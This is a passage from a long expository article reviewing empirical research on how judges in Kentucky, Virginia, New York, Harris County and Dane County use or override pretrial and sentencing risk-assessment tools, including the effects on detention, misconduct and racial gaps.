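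The range understates the uncertainty because it treats the 80 percent as exact. If judges had heard the risk level in 70 percent of cases before the law, the bottom of the range would be 3.4 points. If they had heard it in only half, the bottom would be slightly below zero, and the label alone could explain the whole difference at the cut-off. The 80 percent depends on two estimated gaps, one of them from the short period before the law. Those gaps are not statistically different from each other, so the true share could be close to 100 percent, which would put the recommendation's effect at the top of the range.

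Albright also made a simpler and more convincing check, looking only at people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk points, about 7 percent of cases. They had no convictions, no pending case and no missed court dates. Judges could easily see that these people were low risk without a label, yet had been requiring money from about a third of them. After the law, the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. The change is unlikely to have come from judges learning something new about these defendants' records.

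Albright's estimate for cases near the cut-off fell from 50 percent in her March 2024 draft to the adjusted range of 30 to 40 percent in April 2025. McKay (2025) repeated the 50 percent figure in *Who decides?*, a magazine article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. The paper has not been through its final review. Albright (2025) listed it in December as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

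### Protection from blame, or something else

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover. Her results fit this account, but they would also fit several others.

The recommendation may have given judges information. A judge who had taken "moderate" to mean quite dangerous might reasonably change her mind on learning that the state recommends releasing everyone in that group. This kind of learning cannot happen in Albright's model, where a recommendation can reveal only which level a defendant is in. Learning is a less plausible explanation for defendants with no points, though a judge might have overestimated how often they fail too.

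A judge may also defer to the legislature because lawmakers are entitled to decide how the harm of jailing people compares with the harm of missed hearings. Convenience may matter too. Saying "flight risk" takes only a second, but releasing the defendant requires no explanation, and on a call that lasts a few minutes the judge may choose release because it is easier.

Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the judges most exposed to blame changed the most, and the April 2025 analysis has no measure of exposure. It shows that judges responded to a recommendation when the score had not changed. That is an important finding, but the judges' motive is an inference.

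Evidence from other settings has the same limit. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on sentencing guidelines, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. In otherwise similar cases, judges gave longer sentences when the error raised the recommendation and shorter ones when it lowered it. The recommendation clearly mattered, but a judge who trusted it as a sound summary of the case would have reacted the same way as one who wanted protection. Immigration officers also released far fewer people after their agency withdrew release recommendations, although the predictions changed at the same time.

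Albright's wording has varied. The March 2024 abstract refers to "reputational cover" and the April 2025 abstract to reduced "liability". An undated abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", and concludes that algorithms can work through "preferences as well as predictions". Of the three descriptions, the Kentucky records best support this last one, which is broad enough to include deference and convenience.

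### Who benefited from the recommendation

In Kentucky, bail recommendations seem to have widened racial gaps, even though they applied equally to everyone with the same score. Albright found in a March 2024 draft that about 30 percent of both Black and white defendants got lenient bail before the law. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

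Differences in risk scores do not account for this. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4, against 5.3 for white defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points. Among people with the same score, white defendants were consistently more likely to get lenient bail once the recommendation applied, but not when the score was too high for it to apply.

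Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, not from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less for all defendants. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

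This can happen even when no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases, and both start by giving lenient bail to 30 percent of defendants of each race. The first works in a county where 5 percent of defendants are Black, and she raises her rate to 50 percent for both races. The second works in a county where 40 percent are Black, and she raises hers only to 35 percent for both. Across the two counties, 44 percent of white defendants now get lenient bail, compared with 37 percent of Black defendants.

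Kentucky's counties vary widely in racial makeup. In more than half of them, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 percent. Albright found that judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation by about 4 points less. She suggested that judges in racially mixed places may expect a lenient recommendation to give them less political protection. That is possible, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural. City judges might have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, such as different elections or different kinds of crime.

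Stevenson's earlier study had similar results. According to Albright, it found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law, and that the change in racial disparities disappeared once Stevenson allowed each circuit court its own trend.

The April 2025 version of Albright's paper drops this analysis. It uses race only as a control variable, and its abstract no longer includes the claim about Black–white gaps. Albright does not explain the change, and she may have cut the section for reasons other than doubt about the results. Still, the detailed estimates appear only in a superseded draft, so they deserve less weight than her main result.

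### From bail terms to jail and missed hearings

Albright measures whether judges required money bail, but not whether defendants then stayed in jail, which was the legislature's concern. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

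Kentucky also has a programme that automatically releases people arrested for low-level offences, which gives judges no chance to set money bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the programme cut their total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

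The harm from leniency was mostly missed hearings, and the benefit was much less time in jail. But the programme covers only low-level arrests, and the balance might be worse for a man with 12 points and a pending case. The programme also shows how differently an automatic rule works from advice. House Bill 463 let judges require money from people it recommended releasing, and they kept doing so in about half of cases.

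### Virginia's experiment at sentencing

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation of diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they also departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested that they had other aims.

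*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), the working paper behind that article, explains how these effects were separated. It first compares people on either side of the cut-offs, much as Albright did in Kentucky. Among people convicted of nonviolent felonies, those who just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore kept about six in a hundred people near the cut-off out of jail or prison, an effect close in size to Albright's estimate for bail.

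Most decisions did not depend on the algorithm's recommendation. Judges overrode 57 percent of recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of recommendations against it. Fear of blame could explain the harsh overrides but not so many lenient ones, so judges must have had some other motive in many of the lenient cases.

Comparisons at the cut-offs show how a recommendation affects only people near the line. To measure how the whole policy affected punishment, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after courts adopted the tool. The nonviolent tool's net effect on incarceration and sentence length was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large change. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

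Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, even though shifting the same amount of prison time toward people who are likely to reoffend should reduce crime.

### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. They compared people just above and just below a cut-off, who are alike except that one group is more often locked up. Their finding rules out one possible explanation, that prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend and so cancels the benefit of keeping them off the streets.

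Another possible explanation is that the tool does not predict well enough. Even under ideal conditions, the predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffends. This statistic, known as R², is usually low when the outcome is a yes or a no, even if the predictions are useful. Suppose a tool split people into two equal groups, with 20 percent reoffending in one and 30 percent in the other. The split would explain only 1.3 percent of the variation, though most people would find the difference worth knowing. Both Virginia's score and one that Stevenson and Doleac built sorted many defendants by risk. Nobody knows how much of this risk judges could already see without the scores.

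Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on how judges treated young defendants. Young defendants tend to get high scores, but Virginia's judges often followed the old norm of sentencing them more leniently.

The scores did influence the judges. Adoption of the tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be in jail or prison, relative to older defendants, and lengthened their sentences by 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' relative likelihood of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points instead of 4, and their sentences would have lengthened by 53 percent instead of 12. By overriding recommendations, judges prevented nearly three-quarters of the relative rise in young people's incarceration that full compliance would have caused.

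This is good evidence that judges' aims matter, and it complicates how researchers usually count their mistakes. If a judge releases a 19-year-old with a high score and he reoffends, researchers comparing her decisions with the tool's will count a prediction error. But she may have predicted his behaviour correctly and thought he should have another chance anyway. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated both judges' errors and the benefits of correcting them.

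Judges may underestimate how often young people reoffend, and the sentencing records can't rule this out. A judge will give a young man the same sentence whether she thinks he will soon grow out of crime or thinks he deserves mercy. Mercy is the more likely explanation, given the long legal tradition. It probably also explains some leniency at bail, as Stevenson and Doleac expect, although judges aren't supposed to consider it there.

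### Race in Virginia's courts

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentencing across Virginia as a whole, even though Black defendants had substantially higher risk scores than white defendants. Their estimates were too imprecise to exclude a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly without any scores, so the tool's effect on the gap depends on how much it adds to that disparity.

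In the courts where the low-risk designation influenced judges most, however, racial disparities grew after the tool was introduced. Black defendants' higher scores explain part of the increase. The rest came from overrides, because judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

Albright's draft shows a different pattern. In Kentucky the racial gap came mainly from judges in different places responding differently to the law, whereas in Virginia's most responsive courts it came partly from unequal treatment of people with equal scores. Making judges follow the recommendations more closely would address the unequal overrides but not the unequal scores. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, full adherence might have widened Virginia's racial gap slightly, but the result was not robust.

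### A tool for longer sentences that had the opposite effect

Virginia's Sentencing Commission intended its sex-offender risk scores to allow longer sentences for people at high risk, and the scores came with no new recommendation for leniency. As intended, sex offenders who scored just high enough for the wider sentencing range were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below the cut-off, and their sentences were 34 percent longer. But across all sex offenders, incarceration and sentence lengths fell after courts adopted the tool. Judges must have reduced sentences for people with low scores by more than they increased them for people with high scores.

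Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, because it was a second opinion they could point to if things went wrong. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in American political attack ads in the 1980s. Many of the judges they interviewed described the same lopsided blame that Albright's model assumes.

If that is right, a low score can protect a judge's reputation even without official advice to be lenient. Alternatively, the scores may have made sex offenders as a group seem less dangerous than judges had assumed. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less satisfying, because the tool ranked offenders against one another without estimating how likely any of them was to reoffend. They had data on few sex offenders and ran a limited number of checks, so the protection hypothesis is a reasonable guess that still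 needs a direct test.

### When judges stop using the scores

Judges in Virginia appeared to use the risk scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find them useful. The decline resembles the one in Kentucky, where most of the increase in release without posting bail disappeared within five years. Albright's data end after two years, so her estimates cover the period when the recommendation was new and may be a poor guide to its effect today.

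Stevenson and Doleac conclude that risk assessment is unlikely to be an effective way to carry out reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. Kentucky is a partial exception. Its judges faced no penalty beyond having to give a brief reason, yet in the short run they made about 50 percent more lenient decisions than before. But for a legislature that wants a lasting reduction in money bail, the later fading of this effect matters more than the increase in the first two years.

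## Judges compared with one another and with the tool

The Kentucky and Virginia records show how often judges departed from the advice, but not whether they picked the right people to release. To check that, researchers have to compare the people a judge released with those the tool would have released. The judge jailed some of the people the tool would have released, so researchers can't observe how they would have behaved if released.

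### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a tool would also release 80, starting with the lowest scores. The judge is then neither stricter nor more lenient than the tool, and they differ only in whom they release. Suppose they agree on releasing 70 people and holding 10. The judge then releases 10 people whom the tool would hold and holds 10 whom it would release.

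Of the 70 people whom both the judge and the tool would release, 8 miss court or get arrested again. So do 4 of the 10 whom only the judge releases, so the misconduct rate among the people she releases is 12 out of 80, or 15 percent. The tool's rate depends on the 10 people she jailed and it would have released. If one of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the tool's rate is 9 out of 80, about 11 percent, which is lower than the judge's. If six would have, its rate is 17.5 percent, which is higher. The selection problem is that the court has no record of what those 10 people would have done if released.

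Angelova and colleagues compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the tool under two extreme assumptions about jailed defendants. They found that 98 percent of the judges did worse than the tool if every jailed defendant would have behaved well, and none did if every one would have failed. These assumptions therefore don't settle how many judges did worse. Researchers also can't simply assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that the score does not reflect.

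Near-random assignment offers a way around this problem. Many courts assign cases by rota, so judges who work similar shifts see much the same mix of people. If a colleague releases all 80 of the people the tool would release from her own hundred, and 9 of them fail, the tool's failure rate is about 11 percent for her caseload and should be about the same for the first judge's.

Few judges release every defendant below a given score, so Angelova and colleagues estimated the misconduct rate that would result if one did. For the defendants below that score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among those she released. They then drew a straight line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. If judges who release 80 percent of the group see 15 percent misconduct, and judges who release 90 percent see 14.5 percent, the line reaches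 14 percent at full release. Repeating this at different scores gives an estimate of the misconduct rate that would result from following the tool at each judge's own release rate.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judges. This requires little extrapolation for defendants with low scores, since at least one judge usually released all of them, but more for defendants with high scores.

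### The claim that an algorithm could do better

The modern claim that algorithms could beat bail judges comes largely from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine learning model on New York City cases and simulated the releases it would have made. Two of that paper's authors look back on it in a later review of algorithms in criminal justice. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, report that judges were releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. The judges also differed greatly from one another. The most lenient fifth released nearly 25 percentage points more of their defendants than the strictest fifth. The model predicted missed court dates better than the judges did, and its releases would have reduced both jailing and racial disparities, according to the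 summary by Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*

The simulation gave the model the final decision in every case, so it shows what an algorithm might achieve by replacing judges, which no court proposes. It does not show what happens when judges can override the algorithm. The result may also not apply to simpler tools or other courts. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the tool did no better than the judges.

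Researchers can also ask judges for their forecasts directly, which avoids confusing what judges predict with what they want. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the correlation between those forecasts and what the defendants did over the next 20 years was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, forecasting two decades of someone's life is much harder than forecasting the few months before a trial.

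### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues applied their method to a city where judges had a tool's advice and could depart from it. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases.

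Judges received a report with the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record. It also contained facts the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges usually decided on the basis of this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes.

Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so judges did pay some attention to the advice.

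These override rates measure whether the defendant got out of jail, not what the judge ordered, so a defendant who paid bail counts as released. Judges had set money bail for 32 percent of the people who got out in line with the tool's advice. By the standard Albright used in Kentucky, those decisions would count as harsh overrides, and judges would have overridden about 40 percent of the recommendations to release.

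Misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. Angelova and colleagues' 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90–10 split and again finds most judges' overrides no better than chance. The more detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

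Angelova and colleagues calculate that the city would have had about 300 fewer instances of misconduct a year if judges had released the same number of people but followed the tool's ranking. They estimate the saving to society at about $2.8 million.

### How secure the comparison with chance is

The claim that most judges could do better by flipping a coin implies, surprisingly, that the defendants they jailed were much safer than those they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among released defendants and is estimated at 14.7 percent for all defendants, including those in jail. Because only about a sixth of defendants stayed in jail, both figures can be right only if the jailed defendants' misconduct rate would have been about 9 percent had they been released.

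The 9 percent rate for jailed defendants is very sensitive to error in the 14.7 percent figure, which has a standard error of one percentage point and could easily be off by that much by chance. Adding one point to that figure would raise the rate for jailed defendants to almost 15 percent, and adding two would put it above 20. The judges may well have jailed people who were as risky as those they released, or somewhat riskier.

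Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with other methods, other definitions of misconduct and separate groups of defendants. The comparison between judges and the tool changed little across these checks, but the comparison with chance changed a great deal.

| Version of the analysis | Judges who did worse than the tool | Judges who did worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
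| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for when the judge was on duty | 97% | 41% |
| Counting only missed court dates | 76% | 20% |
| Counting only new arrests | 89% | 84% |
| Counting only new violent arrests | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Defendants aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |
| White defendants | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |

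When only missed court dates count as failures, four in five judges did at least as well as chance. The judges evidently had some sense of who would miss court, but they were bad at predicting who would be arrested again. New arrests dominate the main result because about three-quarters of the people who failed were arrested again without missing court.

The tool outperformed judges with a fairly simple points system. When Angelova and colleagues built a machine learning model like Kleinberg's from the same facts, it lowered misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points more than the tool did. Ninety-five percent of judges did worse than that model.

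### What the better judges do differently

Most judges heard too few cases to tell confidently whether a given judge beat the tool. Angelova and colleagues therefore put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90 percent chance that she did worse than the tool, and put all the others in the stronger group. The stronger judges handled about a fifth of the cases. Misconduct among the people they released was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the tool, compared with 3.5 points higher for the weaker judges.

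Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so luck alone does not explain the differences between judges.

The stronger judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, at similar scores and for people with similar records, so greater deference to the tool does not explain their success. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics, so it could be a coincidence.

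The groups differed in how they used information that the tool did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts that the tool also used. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than their model, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was useful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which means that what they added was harmful. This comes close to the count of successful hunches that Meehl had asked for. It suggests that some judges do notice "broken legs", the exceptional facts that justify overriding a prediction, but that most depart from the tool over exceptions that aren't real.

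It is much less clear what the stronger judges were noticing. Among people with the same score, the weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release those with an out-of-state address, while the stronger judges were 3 points less likely. But everything that Angelova and colleagues could code from the reports explains only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which the weaker judges fell short, and almost none of the stronger judges' advantage.

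In a survey, the stronger judges were more likely to rate mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances as important in deciding on money bail, and less likely to rate race as important. This is weak evidence of how they decide, because only 28 judges answered and people do not always know or admit what influences them.

The stronger judges also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, they were 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision, and 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment. Angelova and colleagues treat the lower misconduct rate as evidence that these judges were better at choosing whom to release. If treatment and supervision work, though, the judges may have chosen no better than their colleagues and instead improved how people behaved after release, and comparing misconduct rates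 cannot show which explanation is right.

Judges differ so much that a single rule on overrides is hard to defend. Forcing all of them to follow the tool would discard the stronger judges' corrections. Angelova and colleagues make this point and cite supporting research, including Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. But a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would first have to identify them, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that.

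### The effect of somebody else's crime

The weaker judges also seem to account for the extra strictness that followed another defendant's violent arrest. Across the 51 judges who had heard such a case, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The fall was 5.6 points for the weaker judges, while the stronger ones did not change. (The gap between the groups narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance.)

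A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows the weaker judges' release rates falling to about 12 percentage points below normal two shifts after the case, then recovering by the fourth shift. Non-white defendants bore most of the effect, as their chance of release fell by 10 points, compared with less than one point for white defendants.

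The extra strictness did not detectably reduce misconduct among people who were still released, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction.

A vivid memory that fades within a few days fits the details better than Albright's alternative explanation, that publicity makes judges afraid of blame. The analysis compares judges who had just heard such a case with colleagues working at the same time, and publicity would have reached all of them. The judge who heard the case was also usually not the one who had released the person arrested, so she had no mistake of her own to be blamed for. Even so, she may be remembering how much trouble a colleague is now in.

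### Whether preventing misconduct is the judge's only aim

Researchers can call an override a mistake only if they know what the judge was trying to do. Angelova and colleagues assume that bail judges rank people by their risk of misconduct and release everyone below some limit. Bail law supports this assumption, but judges may have other aims, and the researchers test several of them.

When Angelova and colleagues weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still do worse than the tool. This counts against the explanation that the weaker judges care mostly about serious crime and do not mind a few more missed hearings, because such judges should look better when serious crimes count for more.

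Among defendants with the same underlying risk, about two-thirds of judges produced a larger gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants than the tool would have. The judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to have smaller gaps. These results suggest that the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally.

Leniency toward young defendants, which Stevenson and Doleac found at sentencing in Virginia, cannot explain much here either. A judge who accepts more risk from every young defendant will look inaccurate when researchers pool all ages. But she should look no worse than the tool among young defendants alone, because her leniency applies to all of them and does not change how she ranks them by risk. Yet 84 percent of judges did worse than the tool among defendants aged 25 or younger.

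However, splitting defendants by age, race, schooling and the seriousness of the charge cannot reveal every motive. A judge may want to release a man who cares for a sick parent, and such men are found in every group. The behavioural research organisation ideas42 (2021) describes judges who weigh reasons for and against release and have "a number of other stakeholders to satisfy". When researchers asked one judge how likely a return to court should be before she would release someone on a promise to come back, she answered, "I have never thought about it that way."

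That answer does not undermine the method, because a judge can rank people by risk without thinking in percentages. A judge's wish to satisfy other people is a greater problem, because it may lead her to jail someone she believes is safe. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges have aims the law forbids, the results would still show that they fall short of their legal task, but not that they predict badly. The evidence that judges fall short of their legal task is strong. Many judges probably also predict badly, given how they reacted to the unrelated arrests, but that conclusion depends on assuming they have no forbidden aims.

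### Lenient overrides and the fear of blame

The figure of 54 percent is compatible with the blame account, even though that account predicts few lenient overrides. Judges had set money bail for 82 percent of the people who got out against the tool's advice, and those people had paid it. Only about 9 percent of all the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining got out without having to pay. In Albright's model, setting bail protects a judge from blame even if the defendant pays and then offends, so judges who feared blame could have produced almost exactly this record.

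Judges with other motives could too. A judge might set bail at $5,000 to keep a man in jail and be wrong about what his family can raise. Angelova and colleagues suspect this happens, because the tool's report omits defendants' finances and the weaker judges did particularly badly when they set money bail. Another judge might set bail in the belief that the prospect of losing the money will bring the defendant back to court. The lenient overrides therefore do little to support or weaken the blame account, although their number alone would seem to refute it.

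Some harsh overrides had a pretrial officer's support. With a supervisor's approval, an officer could advise the judge to depart from the tool, and nearly all such advice was to detain. Officers had given this advice in 31 percent of the cases where a defendant stayed in jail against the tool's recommendation, but in only 6 percent of the cases where the defendant was released as recommended. Among people with the same score and similar records, the advice lowered the chance of release by more than 20 percentage points. In these cases the judge had conflicting official advice and could cite some of it in support of either decision. She may also have trusted the officer because the officer had looked at the case.

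### Which judges follow the advice

Judges in the same system follow the same tool to very different degrees. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases in which a tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed the recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. The area a judge represented, her previous occupation and her age helped predict how often she followed it. Half of the variation between judges was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about them.

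When judges departed from the advice, they often did so because they gave more weight than the tool to criminal history and the grade of the charge. Both are on the record, so neither is private information. Most pretrial tools already mainly measure criminal history, so a judge who gives it extra weight is counting it twice. She may overestimate its predictive value, want to punish the defendant for it, or fear press coverage of his record if he offends after release. The pattern is evidence against the view that judges override the tool because they have information it lacks, but it does not show which of these other explanations is right.

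Judges in New York City also appear to give the charge a lot of weight. The city's assessment, which estimates how likely people are to return to court, recommended release on recognizance (a promise to return) in 88 percent of the 251,917 arraignments covered by Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. It made the same recommendation in nearly 80 percent of felony cases. Judges followed those felony recommendations only about half the time when the charge was nonviolent and less than a third of the time when it was violent, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025).

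A defendant facing a long sentence may have more reason to flee, which could justify some of that difference, but probably not most of it, because the recommendation already rests on the estimated chance of returning. More likely, many judges were thinking about what the defendant might do while free or might already have done.

### What happens when judges follow it more

Anwar and colleagues found that the judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as the judges who followed it least, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. They conclude that if the reluctant judges followed the tool more often, more people could be released with no effect on public safety.

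Counting everyone assigned to a judge, including those she jailed, is a sensible way to avoid the selection problem. If the extra people released by one group of judges had committed many crimes, the crime rate among all of that group's defendants should have been higher. The comparison works only if the two groups received similar defendants. Judges who willingly follow the advice may also supervise people differently or work in areas with different services, so reluctant judges might not get the same results by copying their decisions.

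The results from the mid-Atlantic city are consistent with this. Defendants released by the more lenient judges there did not have higher misconduct rates, although lenient judges would usually be expected to release riskier defendants. Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that judges differ in skill as well as in strictness. A strict judge who is poor at assessing risk can jail many people and still release some of the riskiest defendants.

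Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention shrank as judges followed the tool more closely. In Albright's draft on Kentucky, the racial gap in bail terms widened after the recommendation, but mostly because some judges responded to the advice less than others. Both results suggest that uneven adherence can widen racial gaps more than the recommendations themselves do.

### Whether judges follow rules of their own

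A judge who overrides a formula may be following one of her own. Manchanda and colleagues looked for such formulas in 22,361 bail decisions that 21 magistrates made in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. After hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a bond secured by cash. For each magistrate, the researchers searched for decision trees that would reproduce the decisions. These trees are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants.

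Decision trees with no more than five levels of questions matched between 75 and 100 percent of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21. Manchanda and colleagues conclude that the magistrates generally behave like algorithms. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the percentages exclude decisions that none of the good trees could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's cases. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so a rule that always refused one would have matched most decisions.

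A judge's private information should appear in the decisions that no tree could explain. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and police paperwork for a sample of these decisions and traced every one to an error in the data, a charge outside the county that the data did not include, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. Counting overrides from court data therefore mixes real responses to the individual with apparent departures that only reflect errors or gaps in the records.

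Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates follow different rules. When the same magistrate decided two similar cases, the results matched 76 percent of the time, compared with only about 55 percent when different magistrates decided them. One pair of magistrates disagreed on 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. The study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it cannot show whether any magistrate's rule was a good one.

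If a tool counts youth as a risk factor, as the PSA does, its recommendations for most young defendants would match the decisions of one of those two magistrates and differ from the other's. The county's override rate would average the two, so a rate of 50 percent could mean that one magistrate nearly always followed the advice on young defendants while the other hardly ever did.

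## Experiments that give or withhold the advice at random

Comparisons between judges depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A court can partly avoid this by choosing at random which cases come with advice. The two groups of cases should then be alike in every other way, so a difference in the decisions must come from the advice or from chance.

Dane County, Wisconsin, and the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe it was the first such trial of algorithmic risk scores in a working criminal court. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

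### How the trial worked

A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation from the county's release matrix, and the age and criminal history behind the scores. For odd-numbered cases, the judge got no printout. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the employee knew which numbers were pending. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers know what the tool would have advised in hearings where the judge got no printout.

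*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see the printout too, so some of its effect may have come through what they argued.

The judges were court commissioners, who handle first appearances in the county. Greiner, Halen and colleagues watched several sessions and reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020) that a hearing typically lasted 3 to 7 minutes. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from a lawyer on each side. The defendant was present but did not usually address the court. If the prosecutor agreed to release without payment, the commissioner ordinarily ordered it.

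Commissioners chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no payment up front. Wisconsin's procedure for detaining someone outright was so burdensome that nobody used it, and the state has no bail bond companies. A commissioner who wanted to keep a defendant in jail therefore had to set bail higher than the defendant could pay.

The two main papers on the trial use interim data on 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. The cases come from the trial's first 12 months, with a year of follow-up. In Imai and colleagues' data, 29 percent of defendants missed court, 28 percent were arrested again and 6 percent were arrested for a violent offence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses what it calls a slightly updated version of the data. Its 2024 preprint, the source of the detailed figures below,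 reports 18, 25 and 5 percent for the same outcomes. Because the first figure changed so much, the results for missed court dates need more caution than the others.

### How often the judge and the tool disagreed

When the judge saw the recommendation, she departed from it in about 24 percent of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that she went against it in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, and an article on The Good Men Project gives 30 percent as the share in which she rejected the advice. That figure comes from hearings without a printout, where she had no advice to reject.

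| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Same decision as the tool | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail where the tool advised a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
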